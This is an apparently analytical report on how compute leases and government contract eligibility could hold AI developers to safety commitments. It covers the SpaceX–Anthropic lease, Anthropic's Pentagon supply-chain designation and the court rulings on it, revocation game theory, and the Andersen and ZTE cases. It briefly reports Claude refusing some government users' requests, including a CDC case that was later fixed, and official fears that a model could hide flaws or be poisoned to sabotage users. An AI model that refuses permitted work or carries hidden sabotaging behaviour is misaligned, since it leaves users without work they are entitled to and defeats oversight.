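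Suppose the $1,000 billion firm from the earlier examples, which can save $30 billion by skipping a precaution, rents equal amounts of capacity from four cloud companies. If permanently losing one of them cost the firm a quarter of its value, $250 billion, a 12% chance of that loss would be enough to make it take the precaution. But if it could find new capacity within a few months, it would lose only the cost of moving. PitchBook (2026) estimated in the second quarter that an emergency move off SpaceX's capacity would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. A company would not spend $30 billion to avoid a $5 billion loss, even a certain one. The monthly price of the SpaceX deal has since grown about two and a half times. If the cost of moving grew in proportion, it would be at most about $12 billion.

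A small stake can still secure inexpensive promises. If a security upgrade cost $100 million, avoiding a 3% chance of a $4 billion loss would justify it. So a cloud company might get a developer to protect its weights properly, but not to hold back a profitable model for a year.

A developer that owns its chips has even less compute access at stake. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centers, so no cloud company can cut it off. If TSMC stopped making chips for Google, the ones it already had would keep working. Anthropic has moved only partly in this direction. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Some of these leases are for data centers that partners will run for Anthropic alone, under a program called Anthropic Direct.

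Under the program, Anthropic relies on landlords and lenders instead of cloud companies, which compete with it. In one arrangement that Epoch AI describes, investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo have committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that buys racks of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chipmaker Broadcom backs the deal. The lenders care about the rent, and they can claim the equipment if the payments stop. They have little reason to watch how Anthropic trains its models, so they would make poor holders of a safety stake unless a law or the lease gave them that responsibility.

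Having many suppliers does little to protect a developer from a government. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are all American, as are Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and a single US government order could cover all of them. Suppliers could in theory agree to refuse a developer that broke its safety rules, but such a boycott by competitors might break antitrust law. So only a government, or a licensing body that covered all of a large developer's chips, could credibly threaten to cut off most of the developer's compute.

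### The SpaceX lease

In May 2026 SpaceX publicly claimed the power to take compute back from Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, on safety grounds. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, but now said he had spent time with its senior staff and been impressed.

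SpaceX also had commercial reasons to rent out Colossus 1. xAI had built it to train its assistant, Grok, which never had enough users to use all its capacity. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking the site to its other data centers because of delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and a large customer would help the sale.

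Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that took the right steps to make AI good for humanity, and that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity." In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

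Nobody outside the two companies knows whether Musk's condition is in the contract. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that it was not in the press release. Willison (2026) quoted the passage on the deal in SpaceX's prospectus, which mentions a right to cancel on 90 days' notice but does not mention harm. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it did not have to file the agreements, partly because either side could end them so easily.

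The length of the lease was also unclear at first.

| Where the terms appeared | Price | When either side can leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX's prospectus, May | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |
| Musk's posts, late May | Not mentioned | After 180 days, then on 90 days' notice |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, June | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | After three months, then on 90 days' notice |
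| Anthropic's prospectus, October | About $3.1 billion a month from December, up to $120.5 billion in all | From January or March 2027, depending on the agreement, then on 90 days' notice |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described the first version as a three-year deal worth nearly $45 billion. Musk then called it a 180-day lease. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so he may have been describing the same contract as the amended prospectus. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the compute back if supplies got "super tight". He also promised Anthropic a reasonable off-ramp.

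By June, Anthropic's deal with SpaceX covered about 325,000 chips in two data centers. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes how the deal changed after that. The October terms protect Anthropic more than the earlier ones did. Neither side can give notice on the first agreement before January 2027, so SpaceX could not take back any capacity that way until about April 2027.

After that, SpaceX will not need a safety clause to leave, because it will be able to do so for any reason or none. This weakens the lease as a stake in the same way as the Commerce Department's power to act if "circumstances change", because Anthropic could behave well and lose the compute anyway. One investor told Roytburg that the deal had an 80% chance of lasting two years, and that the other 20% was a bet on Musk himself. Suppose a serious safety failure would raise the chance of losing the lease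 from 20% to 25%. If moving would cost Anthropic $5 billion, the lease gives it only a $250 million reason to avoid the failure. Musk's remark about tight supplies makes this worse, since a chip shortage has nothing to do with how safe Claude is.

It is also unclear how reluctant SpaceX would be to end the deal. Anthropic seems to have provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, more than the US government did. But SpaceX told the SEC in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce. That could remain true while chips are scarce, but if demand for compute fell, SpaceX would depend much more on Anthropic's rent.

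"Harm humanity" is too vague to be a good trigger, whoever decides whether it has been met. It could cover a model that helped with a cyberattack, put people out of work or expressed politics someone disliked, or it could cover only a catastrophe. Anthropic can't tell from the phrase what to do differently. If it means only a catastrophe, the threat also comes too late, as does any penalty after a disaster.

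SpaceX's contract with Google contains a much more usable trigger, though it protects the customer against a failure to deliver. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, SpaceX had to provide about 110,000 chips by September 30, 2026. If it failed, it had a one-month grace period, after which Google could either end the contract or keep the chips it had received and pay proportionally less. Both sides can check the number of chips and the date, so they would rarely disagree about whether SpaceX had failed.

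A safety condition could copy this form. A compute contract might require the developer to give an agreed outside evaluator access to each new frontier model for 30 days before release. If the developer did not, it would have a month to fix this. After that the supplier would stop adding capacity, and three months later it would start withdrawing existing capacity, a tenth at a time, until the evaluator had finished its work. The developer would know what to avoid and how to get its capacity back, and customers would have time to move. The test would be narrow enough that a developer could meet it and still release a dangerous model. But a judge or an arbitrator could decide whether the developer had broken the condition, so the supplier, which may well be a competitor, would not have to judge whether the model threatened humanity.

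### Training with less compute

Chips might be a weaker stake than they seem if developers need fewer of them to build powerful models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

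A run of 10^26 operations is small by current standards. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 220,000 chips would finish the run in about 13 days, and 22,000 would finish it in a little over four months. That speed is about 40% of the peak for an Nvidia H100, one of the types of chip in Colossus 1. At the price SpaceX was charging in June, the run would cost less than $400 million, or under 4% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter.

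No single supplier could stop a large developer's training run. A developer that lost its largest data center could train the same model elsewhere within weeks, and one that lost most of its suppliers might still manage with the rest. To prevent the run, a government would have to cut off nearly every supplier, including smaller cloud companies that rent out a few thousand chips at a time.

But the final training run is only part of the cost of a new model. Researchers first try many ideas, most of which fail. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer without much compute could finish the model it was already planning, but would probably find improvements for the next one more slowly.

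The stronger reason a cutoff still hurts is that developers have to run their models for paying customers. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the SpaceX capacity was meant mainly for answering Claude subscribers' requests. Better algorithms also make each answer cheaper, but so far demand has grown faster than efficiency. Anthropic's compute spending rose 77% from the second quarter to the third while its revenue rose 47%, partly because the extra capacity was expensive short-term compute. A company in that position has no spare chips to fall back on. If demand leveled off while efficiency kept improving, it would have spare chips, and losing a supplier would hurt it less.

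Some methods that reduce the compute needed to train a model increase the compute needed to run it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute when a model answers can make up for about 100 times less compute in training. A developer that did this could easily stay under a legal threshold for training, but it would need far more chips to serve the same customers, so losing its running capacity would hurt it more. By contrast, Pistillo and Villalobos think that training a new model on the outputs of an older one can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten without necessarily increasing the compute needed to run the new model.

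Efficiency therefore weakens a cutoff most against a developer that does not need customers. If Anthropic's suppliers took away 90% of its third-quarter capacity, it would have to turn away most of its customers, a very serious threat to a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares. But it would still have about $1 billion worth of compute a quarter, enough for two training runs of 10^26 operations each at SpaceX's June price. A rival with a rich owner, or one that expected its next model to give it a decisive lead, might accept losing most of its customers if it could still train models.

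## Eligibility for government contracts

A government can stop buying from a developer without a licensing law, and it can tell its contractors not to use the developer's products in government work. The US government did both to Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose.

### Four ways to lose government business

American agencies can end most contracts whenever they decide that this serves the government's interest, and they can decline to sign new ones. They can do either without accusing the supplier of wrongdoing.

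An agency can also write a safety duty into a contract, such as testing each new model before delivery. If the supplier breaks the duty, the agency can end the contract for cause, and other agencies can take the termination into account when they choose suppliers. The contract makes clear what counts as a breach, but only that contract is directly at risk.

Debarment formally excludes a company from government contracts for a set period. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, officials can debar a company for fraud, bribery or false statements, for a serious breach of a government contract, or for anything else serious enough to show that it is not a responsible supplier. The company gets notice and 30 days to contest it, and the exclusion should generally last no more than three years. Officials can also suspend a company immediately while they investigate.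 The suspension ends within 18 months if no legal proceedings follow.

Debarment and suspension apply across the executive branch, although an agency can make an exception for a compelling reason. Officials can also extend a debarment to affiliated companies that they name and notify, including a parent company that has put its AI division in a subsidiary.

The regulation allows debarment only to protect the government as a buyer, not to punish. Officials therefore have to judge whether the company is trustworthy now. A developer that secretly skipped a safety test, got caught, dismissed the managers responsible and hired an outside monitor could argue that it was trustworthy again. This limit weakens debarment as a deterrent, much as a chance to correct a breach weakens the threat of losing a license, but it also makes it harder for officials to use debarment to retaliate against a company.

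Breaking a voluntary safety framework is not a listed ground for debarment. But a developer that told an agency it was following its framework when it was not might have made a false statement, which is a listed ground.

Excluding a supplier as a supply-chain risk serves another purpose. Congress passed laws allowing this in 2010 (now 10 U.S.C. § 3252) and 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), mainly out of concern that hostile actors could plant faulty or malicious technology in American systems. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) points out that Congress had the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in mind in 2018. Officials have to show that using the supplier's products creates a risk that milder measures would not reduce enough, but not that the supplier broke a rule.

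| Measure | Ground | Warning to the supplier | What it loses | Usual length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ending or not renewing a contract | The government's interest | Whatever the contract provides | That contract | Not applicable |
| Ending a contract for breach of a safety term | The breach | Whatever the contract provides | That contract, and some reputation | Not applicable |
| Debarment | Misconduct that makes the supplier untrustworthy | Notice and 30 days to reply | New contracts with the whole executive branch | Up to three years |
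| Exclusion under the 2010 law | Risk of sabotage by an adversary | None required beforehand | Work on the Pentagon's sensitive systems | No fixed end |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Risk of sabotage or manipulation | Notice and 30 days to reply, except in urgent cases | Work for the agency, including as a subcontractor | No fixed end |

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts of the Anthropic case, most of them undisputed. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

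Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these prohibitions because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model already running on military systems.

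In the fall of 2025, during negotiations to put Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

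In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to the term. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

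Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

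On March 3, Hegseth signed formal determinations under both supply-chain laws. Anthropic received letters announcing them on March 4, but saw the determinations and the reasons for them only after it had sued. That day, Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, but they did not reach one. Pentagon staff had 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, and Anthropic says Hegseth canceled the $200 million agreement.

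In a four-page memo giving the Pentagon's reasons, Michael argued that a supplier that could forbid lawful uses had a veto over military operations, and that because an AI model is a black box, a hostile supplier could hide flaws in it or change its behavior. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and that the company had pressed its case in the media during negotiations. Together, he argued, these things had turned a manageable business disagreement into an unacceptable risk.

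Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Commanders do need to know that the tools they rely on in combat will work, and elected governments, rather than their suppliers, normally decide how to fight.

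Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in military decisions and that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for more than a year. It added that a saboteur would have signed the contract quietly instead of arguing about it in public.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Its challenge to the other measures went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. She blocked those measures on March 26 and ruled most of them unlawful on August 27.

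Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She read the 2010 law as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. There was no evidence that it had considered milder measures, and Michael had assessed the risk himself while negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules assigned that job to its intelligence under secretary.

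Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model, and that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with the company. Lin did rule for the government on one claim about the president's powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

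The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, explains that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of interfering with military purchasing during a war. On September 25 they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the majority opinion, which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because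 the company favored AI regulation, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports his concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

The judges disagreed most about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intentions. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as requiring only skillful control, so Anthropic's actions mattered regardless of its motives. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about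 deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considered unreasonable would count as a risk.

Some of the conflict between the courts comes from the different laws. The 2010 law requires an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which is harder to apply to a contract dispute. The courts also emphasized different facts about Claude. Anthropic cannot access a model that the military is already running, but the model keeps whatever refusals Anthropic trained into it, so Claude may still refuse some of the military's requests. The one such refusal that Lin discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The two courts reached opposite conclusions from the same events about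 whether the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out and whether it had given the company a fair hearing.

| Measure | Court | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Northern District of California | Unlawful for the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Northern District of California | Unlawful |
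| Designation under the 2010 law | Northern District of California | Unlawful |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | D.C. Circuit | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Neither case is over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's judgment. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, since it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018.

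### What government business is worth to a developer

The direct sales at stake were small. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year and $200 million in total. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $200 million in a little over a day. Civilian agencies brought in even less, because Anthropic had offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 in August 2025.

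In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. Spread over two years, that is $100 million a year, which was under 1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion and about 0.03% of the roughly $350 billion that Google's parent, Alphabet, took in during 2024. xAI has more at stake because its parent, SpaceX, also sells rocket launches and satellite services to the government, and would lose far more than its AI contracts if officials debarred the whole group.

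The indirect losses could be much larger than the direct ones. Anthropic estimated that if it could not do business with federal agencies or defense contractors, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from contractors and other defense-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion is 20 times the most it could have earned in a year from the Pentagon agreement.

Some customers began to leave before Lin's injunction. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. A company that earns most of its money from the Pentagon has little reason to risk that income to keep one AI supplier when others are available, even if its lawyers doubt the ban is legal.

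Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have affected Anthropic's suppliers as well as its customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon and also rent Anthropic much of its compute. Taken literally, the ban would have required them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic could then have lost access to chips and data centers as well as government contracts, and its estimate of lost sales does not include that. The ban was never legal, as the government conceded, but companies had to decide how to respond to it weeks before a court blocked it.

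In November, investors valued Anthropic at about 26 times its annualized revenue, which allows a rough comparison:

| What Anthropic loses permanently | Annual sales | Approximate loss of market value | Share of the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pentagon agreement, at its ceiling | $100 million | $2.6 billion | 0.15% |
| Federal agencies and many contractors (assumed) | $3 billion | $78 billion | 4.5% |

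This assumes that the lost sales would have grown as fast as the rest of the business. Under that assumption, even a certain loss of the smaller amount would not be enough to make Anthropic take the $30 billion precaution from the earlier examples. The larger loss could be enough, but only if the chance of losing the business was above 38%. Contract eligibility is therefore a much smaller stake than a license, unless the government also drives away private customers and suppliers.

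Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars, which nobody outside the company can check. Its revenue kept growing quickly, and the government told Lin this showed the company had suffered no real stigma. She gave the argument little weight because her injunction had been protecting Anthropic since March. But the D.C. Circuit left the exclusion under the 2018 law in place throughout, and Anthropic went public in November at a far higher valuation than it had in May. The company could evidently afford this narrower exclusion for a while, although the full loss may not have shown up yet because the Pentagon's phase-out ran until early September.

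### When the stake punishes a kept promise

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it kept a safety commitment, whereas developers in the earlier examples lost something valuable if they broke one. Under Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic would lose its government business if it kept the two prohibitions. This put q₀, the chance of losing the stake without a breach, close to 1, and apparently put q₁, the chance of losing it after a breach, close to 0. With these values, the left side of the earlier condition, (q₁ − q₀) × S > c, was negative, so the stake gave Anthropic a reason to break its promise.

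Giving in might not have saved the business. Lin read a later government filing as an admission that the Pentagon would have worried about sabotage whatever terms Anthropic accepted. If so, the threat gave Anthropic little reason to choose one course over another.

The Pentagon saw itself as securing a different commitment, that its tools would perform any lawful task its officers gave them. It had not agreed to enforce Anthropic's safety rules and had no duty to do so. When a government wants something from a developer that conflicts with the developer's own safety rules, as in this case, contract eligibility will work against those rules.

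Anthropic kept the prohibitions despite the threat. It had given up most of its other restrictions in earlier negotiations, before Hegseth set a deadline, and it went on discussing contract language afterward. Its refusal is some evidence that it will accept losses to keep a promise. But in February it also dropped its promise to pause training. Keeping the prohibitions cost it perhaps a few percent of its value, while pausing could have lost it its place among the leading developers. This fits the idea that companies break promises when keeping them would lose them enough, though two decisions by one company can't establish it.

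Anthropic gave way much faster in June, when the Commerce Department's order made it switch off its best models. That order threatened more of its business, but its terms were also easier to accept. Officials wanted more safeguards in June, whereas in February they had wanted fewer, and Anthropic believed that agreeing would contradict its founding purpose. The company also got a court order 17 days after suing, against every measure except the exclusion under the 2018 law. A supplier that expects quick help from a court has less to fear from a threat, even one the government intends to carry out.

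### Contracts that reward safe conduct

The government could use its purchasing power to support safety commitments, as it already does for security. Anthropic needed a top-secret clearance for classified work and a separate authorization, under a program called FedRAMP, before agencies could use Claude with sensitive unclassified data. Suppliers accept a good deal of inspection to get these approvals and have to maintain their security to keep them.

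Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025, applied a similar idea to the output of AI models. It told agencies to include a term in their contracts for language models requiring the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. If a supplier broke the term and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. The order does not address catastrophic risk, and neutrality is hard to measure, but an agency could use the same combination of a duty, a chance to correct a breach and a penalty to require suppliers to follow a published safety framework.

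Hegseth's January instruction, by contrast, requires suppliers to accept any lawful use, so a developer cannot sell to the Pentagon while keeping extra limits on how the military uses its models. It does not stop a developer from running safety tests or protecting its weights.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may discourage safety commitments further. Many safety frameworks rely on a model refusing dangerous requests, or on the developer withdrawing a model that turns out to be unsafe. If a supplier's motives don't matter, an official could treat either as a risk that the model will fail when the government needs it. The official would still have to conclude that excluding the supplier was necessary and that milder measures would not work. But a developer that wants defense contracts now has a reason to prefer a vague framework to a strict one.

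A safety term in a government contract could be checkable, like the terms of the compute contract suggested earlier. It could require a developer to give government testers each new model 30 days before delivery, report serious security failures within a few days, and tell the agency before weakening its published framework. The agency could end the contract if the developer left a breach uncorrected, and refer the developer for debarment if it concealed one. The agency could also favor developers with good records when comparing bids, so that keeping the commitments led to more sales.

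Such a term could not make a developer keep very expensive promises. If Pentagon contracts are worth $2.6 billion to a developer, a 10% chance of losing them justifies spending up to $260 million on compliance. That would pay for a lot of testing and security work, but not for a year's delay in releasing a leading model. If a breach also led to debarment and put $78 billion of business at risk, the same 10% chance would justify spending up to $7.8 billion.

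Purchasing power works best when the buyer wants the same thing as people worried about catastrophe. The Pentagon is unlikely to enforce limits on its own use of AI, but it has good reason to want models that do not hide flaws, sabotage their users or leak to foreign governments. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" during the D.C. Circuit argument. Since the government accepts that Anthropic's models are no riskier in this respect than other developers' models, the Pentagon could require every AI supplier to pass the same tests for hidden behavior and stop buying from any that refused.

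## Would the threat be carried out?

The Pentagon could announce that it will stop buying from any AI supplier that fails a safety test. If its best supplier failed, the officers who relied on that supplier's models might prefer to keep buying. Whoever controls a license or access to compute might also be reluctant to withdraw it. The earlier examples assumed a value for q, the chance that the holder discovers a breach and acts on it, but gave no reason why a holder would want to act. Closing a company hurts many people besides its owners, and the holder has to decide after the developer has already broken the rule.

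### The revocation game

The situation is a game with two moves. The developer first complies or breaches. If it breaches, the holder either revokes the permission or forgives the breach.

Take the $1,000 billion firm again, with its $30 billion precaution that prevents $200 billion of harm on average. Suppose that closing the firm would cost the holder the equivalent of $300 billion in stranded customers, ground lost to rivals and political trouble. (That figure is invented, and nobody could measure the real one with much confidence.)

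| What happens | Result for the developer | Result for the holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer complies | −$30 billion | 0 |
| The developer breaches and the holder revokes | −$1,000 billion | −$300 billion |
| The developer breaches and the holder forgives | 0 | −$200 billion |

The game can be solved by working backward from the last move. Once the developer has breached, the holder loses $300 billion if it revokes and $200 billion if it forgives, so it forgives. The developer foresees this, so it pays nothing rather than spending $30 billion on the precaution.

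The threat is credible when the holder's cost of revoking, R, is smaller than its cost of forgiving, F. The $1,000 billion that the developer stands to lose does not affect the holder's choice. Doubling it would not make the developer any more careful, and might make matters worse, because a bigger company usually costs more to close. If R were only $100 billion, the holder would be willing to revoke, so the developer would comply and the threat would never be carried out.

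The developer has to guess at R and F. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that an inspector notices the breach, and a 30% chance that the holder would then go through with revocation. That makes q equal to 3%, so the expected loss from a $1,000 billion penalty is $30 billion, the same as the cost of avoiding it. If the developer thought the holder even slightly less likely to revoke, it would cheat.

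The game also leaves out settlement, which is what holders usually choose. The holder can let the company off if it takes the precaution late and pays a fine. Most of the harm has not happened yet, so the holder gets nearly everything from a settlement that it would from revocation, and gives up much less. A threat to revoke that would be believable if the only alternative were doing nothing may therefore not be believable when the holder can settle. A developer that expects a settlement has the same reason to cheat as one that can keep its license by correcting a breach late.

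The best reason for a holder to refuse a deal is that other developers are watching. *When Agencies Go Nuclear* (Daniels 2012) applies the economist Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear deterrence to American regulators. Schelling thought the United States had to honor its commitments in one place so that the Soviet Union would believe them in another. Suppose four other developers would skip the same precaution after seeing the first one let off. Forgiving the first would then cost the holder $1,000 billion in expected harm instead of $200 billion, which is more than the $300 billion cost of revoking. This reason only applies to a holder who expects to be around to deal with the other four, and a minister with a year left in office might reasonably not expect that.

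### What revoking would cost

Carrying out the threat would most obviously hurt the developer's customers. When the government suspended Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, customers could still use its older ones. If it had revoked the company's permission to operate altogether, businesses paying billions of dollars a quarter would have had to rebuild their products on a competitor's model. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, says that companies find flaws in their own code with the same models that the government considered dangerous, so withdrawing them hurts defenders as well as attackers.

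Investors' losses are part of the stake, so in principle a holder should want to threaten investors with them. But those losses also matter politically. Since Anthropic went public, its owners have included ordinary shareholders who had no say in any safety decision. The damage would also reach the suppliers to which Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars. Shareholders and suppliers would all have a reason to ask their representatives to oppose the penalty.

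Closing a domestic developer also helps its rivals. A government may not mind if the customers go to another domestic company that is no more careless, but it will mind more if they go abroad. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might drift toward homegrown models after the June suspension, though he thought China had such models and Europe had no real alternative.

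The government's own dependence on a developer also makes a threat harder to carry out. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March but needed months to remove Claude from its systems. In June it said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider." If it keeps to that, the next threat will be easier to carry out, against Anthropic or any other developer.

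Daniels adds a last move to the game, in which the target can retaliate. According to the article, when agencies use their most destructive powers, Congress or the courts often remove or limit those powers. A developer worth more than a trillion dollars can afford many lawyers and lobbyists.

Most of the harm from carrying out the threat falls at once, on people who know exactly who caused it. Forgiving the developer slightly raises the chance of a disaster that will probably not happen while the responsible official is in office. An official can weigh both honestly and still feel the immediate harm far more strongly, so officials are likely to forgive more often than the comparison would justify.

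### Four cases from other industries

#### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms when its client Enron collapsed. Its employees had shredded Enron documents, and in March 2002 the US Justice Department prosecuted the whole firm for obstruction of justice. A jury convicted it in June. Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, which in effect closed it, and about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs, according to Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*. The formal sentence was a $500,000 fine and five years' probation.

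According to NBC New York, Arthur Andersen collapsed because too many customers could not or would not do business with it. The Supreme Court reversed its conviction in 2005 because of flawed jury instructions, too late to save the firm.

Prosecutors charged Andersen despite warnings that this would destroy the firm. *Andersen's Fall From Grace* attributes their decision partly to the firm's earlier trouble with regulators and its refusal to admit guilt. So those who can make a ruinous threat will sometimes carry it out, at least against a repeat offender that refuses to settle. The threat was easier to carry out because Andersen's clients could move to four other big accounting firms.

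The Justice Department seems to have regretted prosecuting Arthur Andersen. Its manual, updated with Andersen in mind, tells prosecutors to consider collateral damage before charging a company. *Pretrial diversion agreements after Andersen’s prosecution*, a study of data from 1992 to 2021, found that agreements letting companies avoid conviction rose steeply after the case. If AI developers' lawyers know this history, they will expect a similar agreement.

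Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, argues that prosecutors learned the wrong lesson from Andersen's collapse. Using a database of corporate convictions, Markoff found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Prosecutors may have been overestimating R for a decade. They may also have convicted only companies they expected to survive, which weakens the finding, but it is still a reason to be skeptical of predictions of ruin. The law professor Samuel Buell, quoted by Corporate Crime Reporter, thinks the government has to apply the sanction now and then when it cannot reach an orderly settlement, because otherwise companies would face no credible risk of prosecution.

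#### ZTE

The ZTE case comes closest to a stake in the sense used here. In March 2017 the Chinese telecom company agreed to pay $1.19 billion for a long conspiracy to evade American sanctions. The settlement also included an order cutting ZTE off from American exports, which the government suspended as long as the company complied with its terms. After ZTE made false statements to the government, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau activated the order on April 15, 2018.

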